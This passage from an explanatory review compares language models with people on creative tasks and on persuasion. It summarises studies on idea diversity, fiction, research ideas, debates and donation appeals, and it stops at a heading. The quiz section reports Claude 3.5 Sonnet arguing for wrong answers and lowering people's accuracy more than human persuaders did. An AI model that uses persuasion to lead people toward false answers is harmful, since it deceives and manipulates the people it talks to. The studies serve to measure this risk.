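A second meta-analysis, *Generative AI has not yet surpassed humans in creative idea generation*, covers 17 experiments published between January 2022 and January 2025. It found a small lead for AI that was not statistically significant. AI's ideas at first looked more original, but a few studies with very large effects produced that result. A newer review of research up to June 2026, *Evaluation of Large Language Models as Tools, Models, and Partners* (Huang, Liu and Yang, 2026), found that models beat average people in most comparisons on divergent thinking, with g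 between roughly 0.5 and 2.6. This range is consistent with the lead of 0.86 on the alternative uses task, but it does not replace the meta-analyses, because the review chose studies selectively and did not combine them into one estimate. The reviews disagree mostly because they cover different tasks.

### Distance, human raters and AI judges

Psychologists usually define a creative idea as one that is both original and effective. Semantic distance doesn't measure effectiveness. "Use the rope as a parliament of moons" is semantically far from "rope", but it doesn't describe a use for a rope. The DAT doesn't test effectiveness at all, and a program that drew random words from a dictionary should do well on it, because most pairs of words are unrelated. *Beyond Divergent Creativity* (Nakajima, Zuiderveld and Pezzelle, 2026) used such a program as a baseline and introduced a version of the test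 that scores appropriateness as well as novelty. On this version, smaller models often scored as the most creative, while more advanced ones gave more appropriate but less novel answers. The researchers suspect that the later stages of training cause this.

Human raters, who can judge whether a use for a rope makes sense, have found much the same pattern of close averages and a human lead at the top. That lead is therefore not just a result of measuring distances between words. Domanti and colleagues summarize two such studies of the alternative uses task. In one, six raters judged answers from 100 people and six chatbots. The two groups tied, and 9% of the people beat the chatbots. In the other, six trained judges rated answers from 256 people and three chatbots. The chatbots had the higher average, but the best people matched or beat them.

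Rating thousands of answers by hand is slow, so researchers increasingly have a language model do it. Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Why Large Language Models and Humans Converge and Diverge in Evaluating Creativity*, tested how well this works. They asked 293 people for ideas about two workplace problems and about saving water, and had three trained people and six models rate all 1,103 ideas. The average rating from the models had a correlation of r = 0.50 with the average human rating, and individual models ranged from 0.41 to 0.52. If both sets of ratings follow bell curves, the chance that the models and the people agree on which of two random ideas is more creative is

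1/2 + arcsin(r) / π

A correlation of 0.50 corresponds to 67% agreement, compared with 50% from guessing. OCSAI, a program trained to score tests like the alternative uses task, has reached a correlation of 0.81 with human raters, or about 80% agreement.

Human and AI judges disagree partly because they consider different things. Earlier research had identified 26 standards that people use to judge creativity, and the models on average treated only 17 as important. They mostly disregarded context, such as whether a product is fashionable or comes from a well-known brand. In a further experiment with 1,195 people and 15 products from the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, adding such information changed people's ratings but had little effect on the models' ratings. Studies usually use AI judges as a cheap substitute for human opinion, and for that purpose the difference is an error, even if the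 models were arguably right to ignore a brand name.

All 1,103 ideas came from people, so the study does not show whether an AI judge would favour answers written by AI. A judge could rank human ideas sensibly and still skew a comparison between people and chatbots by giving every chatbot answer an extra point for its polished prose.

### Published answers and unmotivated people

Models may have been trained on the tests. The alternative uses task is decades old, and Qiu and Hu note that GPT-3 sometimes reproduced answers from psychology journals and test manuals. A scoring program will rate a rare use for a brick as original even if the model copied it from a list of such uses. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues acknowledge that they could not tell whether the DAT was in the models' training data, since most companies don't disclose what they train on. They recommend that researchers write new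 tasks and keep them secret until the test.

People may not be trying very hard on these tests. Many of these studies recruit participants online and pay them the same amount however good their answers are. Carolus, Koch and Feng (2025) repeated and extended an earlier comparison and concluded that time on task and instructions help people keep up with AI.

GPT-4's two results on the DAT suggest that how it compares with people can depend heavily on who takes the test. It averaged 84.6 in Hubert and colleagues' study and 85.6 at its highest temperature in Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues' study. If scores follow a bell curve, 84.6 put it ahead of about 89% of the paid participants in the first study. In the second, 85.6 put it ahead of only 72% of participants, who had come to the test's website on their own. The two teams counted slightly different numbers of words, but that is unlikely to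 explain the gap. The website visitors had read about a creativity test and wanted to know how they would do, so they were probably more motivated, more creative, or both.

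## Does the creative advantage hold for longer work, real projects and large sets of ideas?

The creative advantage holds only partly. General readers often prefer short texts by models to short texts by people, and models have outscored people at proposing products and solutions to practical problems. But trained writers preferred human fiction to fiction that models wrote from a prompt alone, and AI-generated research ideas lost their lead over human ideas once researchers carried them out. A model's ideas also tend to resemble one another.

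### Stories and other short texts

Bohren, Hakimov and Lalive (2024), in *Creative and Strategic Capabilities of Generative AI*, asked US adults and two chatbots to write up to 1,000 characters about an invention or a future society. The people had ten minutes and earned £2, plus £5 if their text ranked in the top tenth. More than 3,000 other people rated the texts for creativity from 0 to 10. About two-thirds of these raters did not know that any of the texts came from AI.

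GPT-4 beat the main group of 688 unaided people by 1.9 points, while Google's Bard trailed them by 0.9 points. Five research assistants, two of them from an art school, also rated every text and put GPT-4 ahead by only 0.55 points. Prejudice against AI gave the people little advantage, because raters who knew about the chatbots scored texts they believed were AI-written only about 0.1 points lower, and they often guessed wrong.

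GPT-4's lead was smaller among the very best texts. About 43% of its texts ranked in the top 10%, compared with 4% of the main group's, a tenfold difference. For the top 1%, the figures were 8 of GPT-4's 224 texts and 6 of the main group's 688, a fourfold difference in rate. This ratio is rough because only 17 texts ranked that high.

An earlier experiment by Gary Charness and Daniela Grieco used the same task and found the opposite, with AI texts rated below human ones. Bohren and colleagues think the results differ because they used GPT-4 and asked it for creative answers, whereas the earlier experiment used the older GPT-3.5 and only gave it the question.

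*Human vs. LLM Creativity* (2026) compared stories of about 400 Chinese characters on work in the year 2040, a harder task than describing an invention because a story needs a plot. Five trained graduate students rated 25 stories by Chinese undergraduates and 79 by OpenAI's GPT-5. The raters judged the undergraduates' stories more original but GPT-5's more effective (d = 0.84). Effectiveness meant plausible technology, a consistent story and a connection with real trends.

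The originality result was statistically significant when the researchers compared the two groups directly, but not when they added a third group of students who had used GPT-2, a model from 2019. The researchers also found no human lead in originality on ordinary school essays, and concluded that people do better on more demanding creative tasks. However, 13- and 14-year-olds wrote the essays and undergraduates wrote the stories, so the difference could be due to age.

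### Fiction in a famous author's style

The meta-analysis by Holzner and colleagues found that AI was well behind people at creative writing. A later experiment suggests that this depends on how developers train the model and who reads the result. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared three models from 2024 with 28 writers, nearly all of them students or graduates of leading American master's programmes in creative writing. The writers and models produced excerpts of up to 450 words in the style of 50 acclaimed authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. The same writers and 516 college-educated general readers then judged pairs of excerpts, one human and one AI, without knowing which was which. The writers never judged their own excerpts.

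In one condition, the models worked from instructions and examples in a prompt. In the other, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on the complete works of 30 authors, with a separate version for each author.

The paper reports readers' preferences as odds ratios, which are easy to misread. If readers choose the AI excerpt with probability p, the odds of their choosing it are p/(1 − p), and the odds of their choosing the human one are (1 − p)/p. Dividing the first by the second gives

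OR = (p / (1 − p))²

For style, the trained writers' odds ratio after fine-tuning was 8.16. That means they chose the AI excerpt 74% of the time, not the 89% that ordinary odds of 8.16 to 1 would imply. Converting all the odds ratios in this way gives the share of pairs in which readers chose the AI excerpt:

| Readers | Question | Prompted models | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained writers | Closer to the author's style | 29% | 74% |
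| Trained writers | Better written | 27% | 58% |
| General readers | Closer to the author's style | 51% | 80% |
| General readers | Better written | 57% | 70% |

The trained writers clearly preferred human work until the researchers fine-tuned the model. General readers thought the AI excerpts were better written both before and after fine-tuning. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), a second paper on the experiment, gives somewhat different figures for the trained writers, who chose AI in 17% of cases before fine-tuning and 62% after. It also reports that, when giving their reasons, general readers mostly mentioned flow, clarity and how easy a text was to follow, while the trained writers discussed narrative voice, imagery, syntax and the inner lives of characters.

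General readers also barely agreed with one another about quality. Cohen's kappa measures agreement, with 0 meaning that people agree no more often than chance and 1 meaning that they always agree. For general readers it was 0.08 with the prompted models and 0.12 with the fine-tuned one. For the trained writers it was 0.41 and 0.67. The trained writers mostly agreed on which excerpt in a pair was better, so their 58% preference for the fine-tuned model doesn't mean that they found the excerpts hard to tell apart.

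Fine-tuning seems to have worked partly by removing habits typical of AI prose. The detection program Pangram identified 97% of the prompted excerpts as AI-written but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Among the prompted excerpts, trained writers were less likely to choose those that the program scored as more AI-like, and clichés explained about a sixth of this effect. How much an author had published made little difference to the result.

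The task suited a fine-tuned model because it rewarded imitation and the model had trained on everything the author had written. The human writers were mostly at the start of their careers, so the result does not show that the model writes as well as the authors it imitated. 450 words is also too short to test whether a plot stays coherent, and Chakrabarty and colleagues say the models of the time could not keep a plot coherent over thousands of words.

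AI prose still has recognizable habits. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) found that leading models, given a simple prompt, identify AI-written text about as well as specialized detectors. Claude Fable 5.2 can often name the company whose model wrote a text. A recognizable style is not necessarily worse, though, and the general readers in Chakrabarty and colleagues' experiment did not mind it.

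Poems by models also share recognizable features. *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (2026) describes a comparison of 5,760 poems by GPT models with 3,874 by people. The models could write correctly in many forms, but they overused rhyme, four-line stanzas, iambic metre and the word "we", and their vocabulary was narrow. The comparison measured style and didn't test which poems readers prefer. The paper also cites a 2024 study in which professional writers assessed stories. Those by models passed three to ten times fewer tests of creativity than those by successful authors.

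### Ideas for practical problems

Models have done better when the task is to propose something useful. *Multi-agent AI systems outperform human teams in creativity* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 114 teams of people with teams of language models, each with three or six members. The six problems included plastic waste, staff turnover and an imaginary pandemic that spreads when people say "sorry". Each human team had up to 12 minutes to agree on one idea. The model teams used GPT-4.1, o3 or a mixture that included models from Google and DeepSeek, and discussed the problems in several formats.

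Five trained judges rated 4,541 ideas from the AI teams and 341 from the human teams, without knowing which were which. The researchers rescaled the novelty and usefulness ratings to run from 0 to 1 and multiplied them to get a creativity score. AI teams averaged 0.297 and human teams 0.151, a difference of d = 1.50. If both sets of scores follow bell curves, a random AI idea would score higher than a random human one about 86% of the time.

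The lead came almost entirely from novelty, on which AI teams averaged 0.53 and human teams 0.31. Usefulness was nearly equal, at 0.58 and 0.57. People also had more trouble combining the two. If novelty and usefulness had been unrelated in the human ideas, their average creativity score would have been 0.309 × 0.569 = 0.176. The actual score was lower because the more novel human ideas tended to be less useful. The same calculation for the AI teams gives 0.310, much closer to their actual score of 0.297.

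The models also led among the highest-scoring ideas, which they did not do on the word tests. The best AI idea scored 0.77 and the best human idea 0.48, but the AI teams had 13 times as many ideas and so more chances at a high score. A fairer comparison is the average of each group's top 5%, which was 0.53 for AI and 0.37 for people. Hu and colleagues suggest that practical problems reward connecting knowledge from different fields, while word tests do not. They also used newer models than many earlier studies.

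Models working alone already scored far above the human teams, averaging between 0.253 and 0.306, so teamwork was not the main reason for the models' success. The best form of teamwork raised GPT-4.1's score from 0.253 to 0.298. Giving the models different personas based on real participants made their ideas more useful but less novel, and left overall creativity unchanged.

Two features of the study may have helped the models. The human participants earned a flat £15 for about an hour, with no bonus for good ideas, so they had little reason to look beyond their first workable one. GPT-4.1 also rewrote every idea in about 100 words of plain language before the judges saw it. This kept polished prose from swaying the judges, but it could have lost or added details, and might have treated rough human ideas differently from neat AI ones.

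*AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues, 2026) compared 200 product ideas from GPT-4 with 200 that business students had produced in 2021. The products were aimed at college students and had to cost no more than $50. College-age Americans rated how likely they were to buy each product on a five-point scale, which the researchers converted to percentages. The average purchase likelihood was 40.4% for the students' ideas, 46.4% for GPT-4's ideas when it had the students' instructions, and 49.3% when its prompt also contained six successful ideas from earlier classes.

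GPT-4 supplied 35 of the 40 best ideas, so its ideas were seven times as likely as the students' to be in the top tenth. Without the six examples, its ideas were still six times as likely. GPT-4's writing style does not seem to be the reason, since having a model rewrite the students' ideas in that style raised purchase intent by less than one point, which was not significant.

In this study, customers rated GPT-4's ideas slightly less novel than the students' (about 36% compared with 41%). Hu and colleagues' models led because their ideas were more novel and about as useful, while GPT-4 led because its products were more appealing, despite being slightly less novel. Hu and colleagues had told the teams that judges would reward novelty as well as usefulness, but GPT-4 was not asked for novel products.

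### What happened when researchers carried out the ideas

Saying that an idea looks useful, or that one would buy the product, is much easier than making the idea work. In 2024, Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto reported that experts rated AI-generated research ideas as significantly more novel than ideas by human experts. The ideas were for experiments on language models, on topics such as bias, coding and factual accuracy. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the AI system searched the research literature, generated 4,000 rough ideas per topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament.

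*The Ideation-Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), a follow-up study, tested whether these ideas led to better research. The team randomly assigned each of 43 researchers an idea from either an expert or the system, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers did not know where their idea came from and could change only experimental details, such as which dataset to use. Each spent an average of 103 hours carrying out the idea, and wrote a short paper. Then 58 experts reviewed the projects, also without knowing the source of the ideas. The table shows the average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 10, before and after the researchers carried out the ideas.

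| Rating | Human ideas before | Human ideas after | AI ideas before | AI ideas after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas began 0.8 to 1.2 points ahead and ended behind on all four ratings, and their scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on each. The evidence that the human ideas turned out better is weaker. If each of the 181 reviews counts as a separate observation, the human lead is significant on most ratings. But the four or five reviews of each project reflect the same strengths and faults, so the project is the better unit. When projects are compared instead, none of the final differences is significant, with only 19 human and 24 AI projects.

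Poor execution probably doesn't explain the drop. People working on AI ideas spent somewhat less time on them (94 hours compared with 113), but reviewers rated both groups about equally on code quality and on how faithfully they followed the idea. Si and colleagues point out that reviewers have to guess whether a bare idea will work, but can see the results of a finished project. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) notes that early AI ideas already seemed novel but often less feasible than human ones.

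The way the system chose its ideas may also have contributed. Selecting a few ideas from thousands because they look good on paper will favour some that look better than they are. A model that could run experiments and discard the ideas that failed would not have to judge them on paper alone, and today's models can do far more of this than Claude 3.5 Sonnet could. They may still be weak at coming up with new ideas, since Epoch AI found in November 2026 that leading models tended to reuse existing ones in its research tasks.

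The result also weakens the evidence from the practical problems and the products. Nobody carried out those ideas, so the judges' usefulness ratings and the customers' purchase intentions were predictions too. They may be better predictions than the reviewers', since a student can say whether a bottle holder would be handy more easily than a researcher can guess how an experiment will turn out.

### How alike are the ideas in a set?

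A company that collects 100 product ideas benefits less if 30 of them are desk organizers, even if each one is good. Researchers usually measure the diversity of a set of ideas the same way the divergent association task scores a list of words. They average the similarity of every pair of ideas and subtract that average from 1.

Terwiesch and colleagues calculated this for their own product ideas and for four other datasets from three earlier studies. Two of the datasets, one of problems and one of solutions, concern businesses that reuse and recycle materials. GPT-3 produced the AI answers on the alternative uses task, and GPT-4 produced the rest, sometimes with human guidance. The ranges in the table come from different ways of prompting.

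| Ideas | Average similarity, people | Average similarity, AI |
|---|---|---|
| Products for students | 0.22 | 0.41 to 0.43 |
| Recycling problems | 0.25 | 0.45 to 0.64 |
| Recycling solutions | 0.38 | 0.56 to 0.68 |
| Consequences task | 0.11 | 0.27 |
| Alternative uses task | 0.17 | 0.19 |

AI ideas were more alike in every comparison, with effect sizes from d = 0.38 to d = 5.54. The largest values are so high partly because the researchers scored each idea by its average similarity to all the others in its set, and these averages vary little from one idea to the next. For the student products, their standard deviation was only about 0.05, so a gap of 0.19 between GPT-4 and people gives a d of about 4. The raw similarities in the table are easier to interpret.

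An average over all pairs can also miss repetition. Suppose a set contains 50 completely unrelated ideas, each listed twice. Half the set is redundant, but only 50 of its 4,950 pairs are duplicates, so the average similarity is 0.01. Terwiesch and colleagues therefore also used a minimum spanning tree, the shortest network of links that connects every idea. In this example, 50 of the tree's 99 links have zero length, which makes the repetition obvious. AI ideas were less diverse on this measure as well.

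Wording explains little of the gap. When a model rephrased all the product ideas in the same style, 80% to 90% of the gap remained. *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* cites research that found similar repetition in stories. Models reused plot elements from one story to the next, while people rarely recreated each other's plots.

Bohren and colleagues found a smaller difference. They grouped texts that expressed the same idea and counted the groups. By their stricter definition of "the same", 28% of GPT-4's texts and 30% of the main human group's were distinct ideas. These figures understate the diversity of people's ideas, because the human set was three times as large and repetition becomes more likely as a set grows. Among the 100 most creative texts from each source, 36% of GPT-4's and 52% of people's were distinct.

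GPT-4 supplied most of the best products even though its ideas were less diverse. The human ideas least like anything GPT-4 proposed also tended to attract fewer buyers. Customers rated equal numbers of human and AI ideas above average for both novelty and appeal. The lower diversity matters more to someone looking for an unusual idea than to someone who wants a product that is likely to sell.

### Do different models have the same ideas?

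Terwiesch and colleagues also combined equal numbers of product ideas from GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 2.0 Pro, DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The mixed set had a diversity score of 0.763, which was higher than any single model's score and not significantly below the human score of 0.773.

These figures make it possible to estimate how similar the ideas of different models were. A set with 25 ideas from each model has 1,200 pairs from the same model and 3,750 from different ones. The average similarity within each model was about 0.26, and for the whole mixed set it was 0.237. The pairs from different models must therefore have averaged about

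(4,950 × 0.237 − 1,200 × 0.264) / 3,750 ≈ 0.23

This is the same as the average similarity between two human ideas. On this task, each model repeated its own ideas but not particularly those of other models. The evidence comes from one task and from models that are now at least a year and a half old, so it can't rule out that today's models have more ideas in common.

### Making a model's ideas more varied

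Choosing a newer model did not reliably help. DeepSeek R1 was among the most diverse models, but OpenAI's o3-mini, released in the same month, was the least diverse of all and kept proposing desk organizers. Terwiesch and colleagues tried several other remedies on GPT-4o, with these results:

| Method | Diversity |
|---|---|
| People, for comparison | 0.773 |
| A different random persona in each session | 0.757 |
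| New solutions to problems that students had identified | 0.739 |
| Random design constraints | 0.735 |
| Drafting ideas, then revising them to be more varied | 0.698 |
| A random Shakespeare sonnet in the prompt | 0.686 |
| Ordinary prompt | 0.679 |
| Making each idea "bolder", twice | 0.575 |
| One idea per session | 0.452 |

Random personas closed about 83% of the gap between GPT-4o and people, while the sonnets closed only 7%. A persona such as a nursing student who works night shifts suggests needs that other students don't have, but a sonnet has little to do with products. Asking for bolder ideas backfired because the model kept adding the same few features, especially scents. Setting the temperature to zero, which makes a model's choice of words less random, lowered diversity from 0.679 to 0.618.

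Asking for one idea per session did worst. A model writing a long list can avoid repeating its earlier ideas, but in a new session it starts again with whatever idea is most likely. The same thing happens when many people separately ask a chatbot for a single idea, and Holzner and colleagues found that people who worked with AI produced less diverse ideas than people who worked without it (g = −0.86).

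But personas do not always help. In the recycling data, random personas made GPT-4's ideas more alike, raising their average similarity from 0.47 to 0.56 when it proposed one problem at a time. In the product task, more eccentric personas, including Martians, moved the ideas further from human ones, but they still clustered together.

A model can also make up for some of its repetition by producing more ideas. Terwiesch and colleagues measured the distance from each human product idea to the nearest one by GPT-4o. As the number of AI ideas rose from 100 to 1,000, the average distance fell from 0.546 to 0.478 and was still falling. For the human idea hardest to match, the distance fell only from 0.762 to 0.711. Someone would still have to pick out the good ideas. The researchers tested these remedies for diversity but not for purchase intent, so it remains unclear whether the more varied ideas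 were as appealing as GPT-4's original ones.

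## Are models more persuasive than people?

In text conversations with strangers, leading models now change people's minds more than champion debaters and professional canvassers do. Earlier comparisons, which used older models and less skilled people, had mixed results.

### Debates between laypeople and GPT-4

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), 900 Americans held ten-minute text debates on questions such as whether students should have to wear school uniforms. Each participant faced either another participant or GPT-4, and a random draw decided who argued which side. Some opponents, both human and AI, received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

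The researchers calculated the odds that a participant would end up agreeing more with the opponent's side. The table compares these odds with those for a human opponent who had no personal information about the participant.

| Opponent | Change in odds | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with personal information | +81% | +26% to +161% |
| GPT-4 without it | +22% | −16% to +77% |
| Person with personal information | −16% | −42% to +23% |

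Only the first result is statistically significant. An 81% increase in the odds means GPT-4 was more persuasive than a person in 1.81 / (1 + 1.81) = 64% of comparisons, excluding ties. GPT-4 also wrote less than people did, because its prompt limited it to one or two sentences at each stage of the debate.

The experiment does not establish that personal information made GPT-4 more persuasive. The paper originally reported a significant effect (P = 0.04), but *Author Correction* (2026) fixed a calculation error, and the comparison of GPT-4 with and without the information now gives P = 0.07.

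The human baseline in these debates was also weak. Participants earned about $3 however well they argued. They also had to argue against their opponent's side, and putting a case into words tends to harden a person's opinion. In every condition except GPT-4 with personal information, participants tended to move away from their opponent's view, so a debater could outperform the average person without persuading anyone.

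### Paid persuaders in a quiz

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money when a quiz taker chose the answer they had argued for. Each of the ten questions had two possible answers, and a random draw determined whether the persuader argued for the right one or the wrong one. Quiz takers knew that their partner could be a person or an AI and might not be helpful. Of the 888 quiz takers, 354 talked to a person, 354 talked to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 180 worked alone.

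When Claude argued for an answer, quiz takers chose it 67.5% of the time, compared with 59.9% when a human did. Both figures overstate the effect of persuasion, since people often choose the right answer without help. Quiz takers who worked alone got 70.2% of the questions right, and the table shows how far each persuader moved accuracy from that level.

| Persuader | Accuracy when arguing for the right answer | Accuracy when arguing for the wrong answer |
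|---|---|---|
| Person | 78.0% (+7.8) | 62.4% (−7.8) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% (+12.2) | 55.1% (−15.1) |

By this measure, Claude had about 1.5 times as much influence as people when arguing for the right answer, and almost twice as much when arguing for the wrong one.

Claude's lead was about 13 points at the start of the quiz and fell by about one point with each question, which would leave roughly 4 points by the tenth. The decline came mainly from questions on which Claude argued for the wrong answer. After quiz takers had remained at least 80% confident in a right answer while Claude argued against it, they followed its advice 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%. The same experience with a human persuader made no significant difference. A model may therefore lose much of its advantage when people can check what it tells them and deal with it more than once.

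The result also depended on the model. In a follow-up with DeepSeek v3, quiz takers chose the answer the model argued for 62.6% of the time, compared with 59.3% for human persuaders on the same types of question. That difference could be due to chance. The follow-up had no human persuaders, so the researchers used those from the first experiment for comparison.

### Experienced debaters and the earlier research

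An older model won only about half of its debates against trained debaters. *This House Debates AI* (Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, in 100 Oxford-style debates against 20 experienced debaters. In this format, two sides argue for and against a motion in front of an audience. Five people rated each debate without knowing who had taken part. Llama won 51.2% of the time and ranked sixth out of 21 on average score.

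With 100 debates, the 95% margin of error on that win rate is 4 to 10 percentage points, depending on how often the raters of a debate agreed, so the result is consistent with a small lead for either side. Llama generally scored higher than people for clarity, confidence and formality, but only equalled them on most questions of substance, such as evidence and originality. The raters were also watching two other parties argue, which is different from having someone try to change their own minds.

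*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) found almost no difference in persuasiveness between models and people, with a combined effect of g = 0.02. Its search, which ran up to May 2025, found seven studies that directly compared the two, including the GPT-4 debates and the quiz. Together they had 17,422 participants and made 12 comparisons.

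As with creativity, results varied widely around this average. Hölbling and colleagues estimate that about three-quarters of the variation between comparisons was not due to chance. Seven of the 12 comparisons tested a single written message instead of a conversation, and five used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. The language model, the format and the subject together accounted for 82% of the variation between studies, but none was significant on its own, and a statistical model with several factors can easily fit 12 results by luck. The meta-analysis is good evidence that early models had no general advantage over people, but it has little bearing on newer models in conversation.

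### Champion debaters and professional canvassers

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) looked for people who were more persuasive than newer models. They ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, three on political attitudes and one on donations.

In the attitude experiments, participants recruited online rated their agreement with a UK policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100. Software then randomly matched each participant with a human persuader, an AI persuader or a chatbot that discussed a neutral, non-political topic. The researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was a person. A typical persuasive conversation had six exchanges and lasted 14 minutes. Afterwards, participants rated their agreement again.

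The neutral chat served as a control, because people's ratings can drift even if nobody argues with them. The researchers measured a persuader's effect as the difference in final ratings between people who talked to that persuader and people who had the neutral chat, after adjusting for their starting views. For example, if people who start at 40 end at 41 after a neutral chat and at 54 after talking to a persuader, the persuader's effect is 13 points.

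That is close to what the AI achieved, an average shift in attitudes of about 12.9 points. The researchers used six models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and prompted them to persuade by providing information, the strategy that had worked best in earlier research. The table compares four groups of people with the AI and gives 95% confidence intervals for the AI's lead.

| Persuaders | Pay | Preparation | Effect (pp) | AI's lead (pp) |
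|---|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | £12 an hour, plus £10 for the top tenth | None | 4.7 | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
| 87 tournament winners | £24 an hour, plus about £8 per conversation and prizes of up to £1,000 | 4 days' notice and 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
| 56 elite debaters | £30 an hour, plus about £8.50 per conversation and the same prizes | 21 days' notice, 8 hours of paid research and 1.5 hours of practice | 8.3 | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |
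| 19 professional canvassers | £140 an hour, plus the same prizes | 7 days' notice | 6.9 | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |

The tournament winners were the best of 1,154 laypeople who had competed at the same task over four rounds. All the debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters voted on which ten proposals to argue, and the other groups had to use the same ones. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm, and half had held 10,000 or more such conversations in their careers.

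Talent and preparation clearly helped the debaters, whose effect was about three-quarters larger than that of random laypeople, but they closed less than half of the gap between laypeople and the AI. The AI's 4.6-point lead over the debaters is based on its average across all three attitude experiments. In the debaters' own experiment, its lead was 6.0 points.

On short creativity tests, models often matched or beat the average person, but the best people stayed ahead. Hackenburg and colleagues looked for a similar pattern in persuasion by estimating a separate effect for each of 275 people. The largest estimate, for a debater who had received coaching, was 9.9 points, which was 4 points below the AI's average in the same experiments.

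These individual estimates are uncertain because most people had only about 8 to 25 conversations. To reduce the effect of luck, the researchers adjusted each person's result towards the group average. Without this adjustment, three of the 318 estimates (43 debaters had two each) were significantly higher than the AI's, but chance would have produced about 16 if every person had been exactly as persuasive as the AI. Somebody may be more persuasive than these models, but the experiments provide no evidence of such a person.

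The AI led on all ten proposals, by 3.0 to 9.6 points. Among participants who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to people, depending on the group. The AI's lead was smaller among participants who already agreed with the proposal, perhaps because they had less room to move up the scale.

The chat software may have held people back. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep out AI-generated text, so debaters had to retype their prepared facts. Human persuaders also could not type while waiting for a reply. Speed mattered a great deal, since coached debaters tied with the models when the researchers limited the models to human writing speed and message length.

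### Donations of real money

Participants lose nothing by changing a survey answer, so in the fourth experiment Hackenburg and colleagues gave each participant a £1 bonus and, after the conversation, let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6 competed against 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, the same fundraising firm, which had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. The researchers prompted Claude to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves, an approach that had worked in an earlier study.

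Claude raised the average donation by 21.3 pence compared with a neutral chat, and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. The difference is 14.7 pence of the £1 bonus, with a 95% interval from 11.3 to 18.1 pence. Participants who talked to Claude were 6 percentage points more likely to donate anything, and those who donated gave about 13 pence more.

Claude was thus more than three times as effective as the canvassers, but this ratio is much less certain than the difference in pence. Only 341 people had the neutral chat, and the interval for the canvassers' effect is 1.5 to 11.6 pence. If Claude's lead over them was 14.7 pence, the true ratio could be from about 2 to 11.

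The amounts were also small. A participant may give away an unexpected pound more easily than £20 of savings, and canvassers' experience may help them more when they ask for a large or regular donation.

### What remains months later

In September 2026 the researchers contacted the participants again. About two-thirds of those in the attitude experiments responded, between five and ten months after their conversations. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, so the AI's lead had shrunk from 5.6 points to 1.5. The AI's remaining effect was statistically significant, with an interval from 0.4 to 3.3, but the human persuaders' was not.

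Participants in the donation experiment received a second £1 bonus about four and a half months after the first. Those who had talked to Claude gave 1.4 pence more than those who had talked to canvassers, but the interval runs from −2.2 to 5.0, so there may have been no difference. Neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect by then.

Most of the fading seems to happen early. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), an earlier study led by Hackenburg, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. If an effect kept shrinking to 40% of its size every month, only about 1% would remain after five months, but in the 2026 experiments about 14% remained after five to ten months. The two studies used different models, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a small part of the change can last.

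The follow-up also makes it less likely that participants raised their ratings just to please the researchers, because someone who did so would have little reason to keep the rating high months later.

### Who was tested, and how

All of these comparisons took place in text, which suits a language model, rather than face to face, where a canvasser can smile, listen and notice when somebody is losing interest. Talking in person might make people much more persuasive, though Hackenburg and colleagues cite recent research in which political messages were only slightly more persuasive on video than in text. To match the AI's result, the canvassers would have had to be nearly twice as persuasive in person as they were in writing.

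The persuaders were also strangers to the people they talked to. In ordinary life, many attempts at persuasion come from a friend, a doctor or a colleague, and people may give more weight to someone they know and trust. The researchers did not test experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians. Champion debaters are used to winning over judges, which is a different skill from finding out what a particular person cares about.

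Participants may also have been unusually willing to listen. They had signed up for paid studies and agreed to have a conversation, and many took part several times. The AI's lead held in participants' first session, so it did not depend on practice. But the experiments did not test people who would never agree to such a conversation, and they might respond differently.

What people know about a chatbot may also affect how well it persuades them. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that telling people about a chatbot's persuasive intent made it less persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which only labelling a message as AI-generated did not make it less persuasive.

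### Getting people to listen

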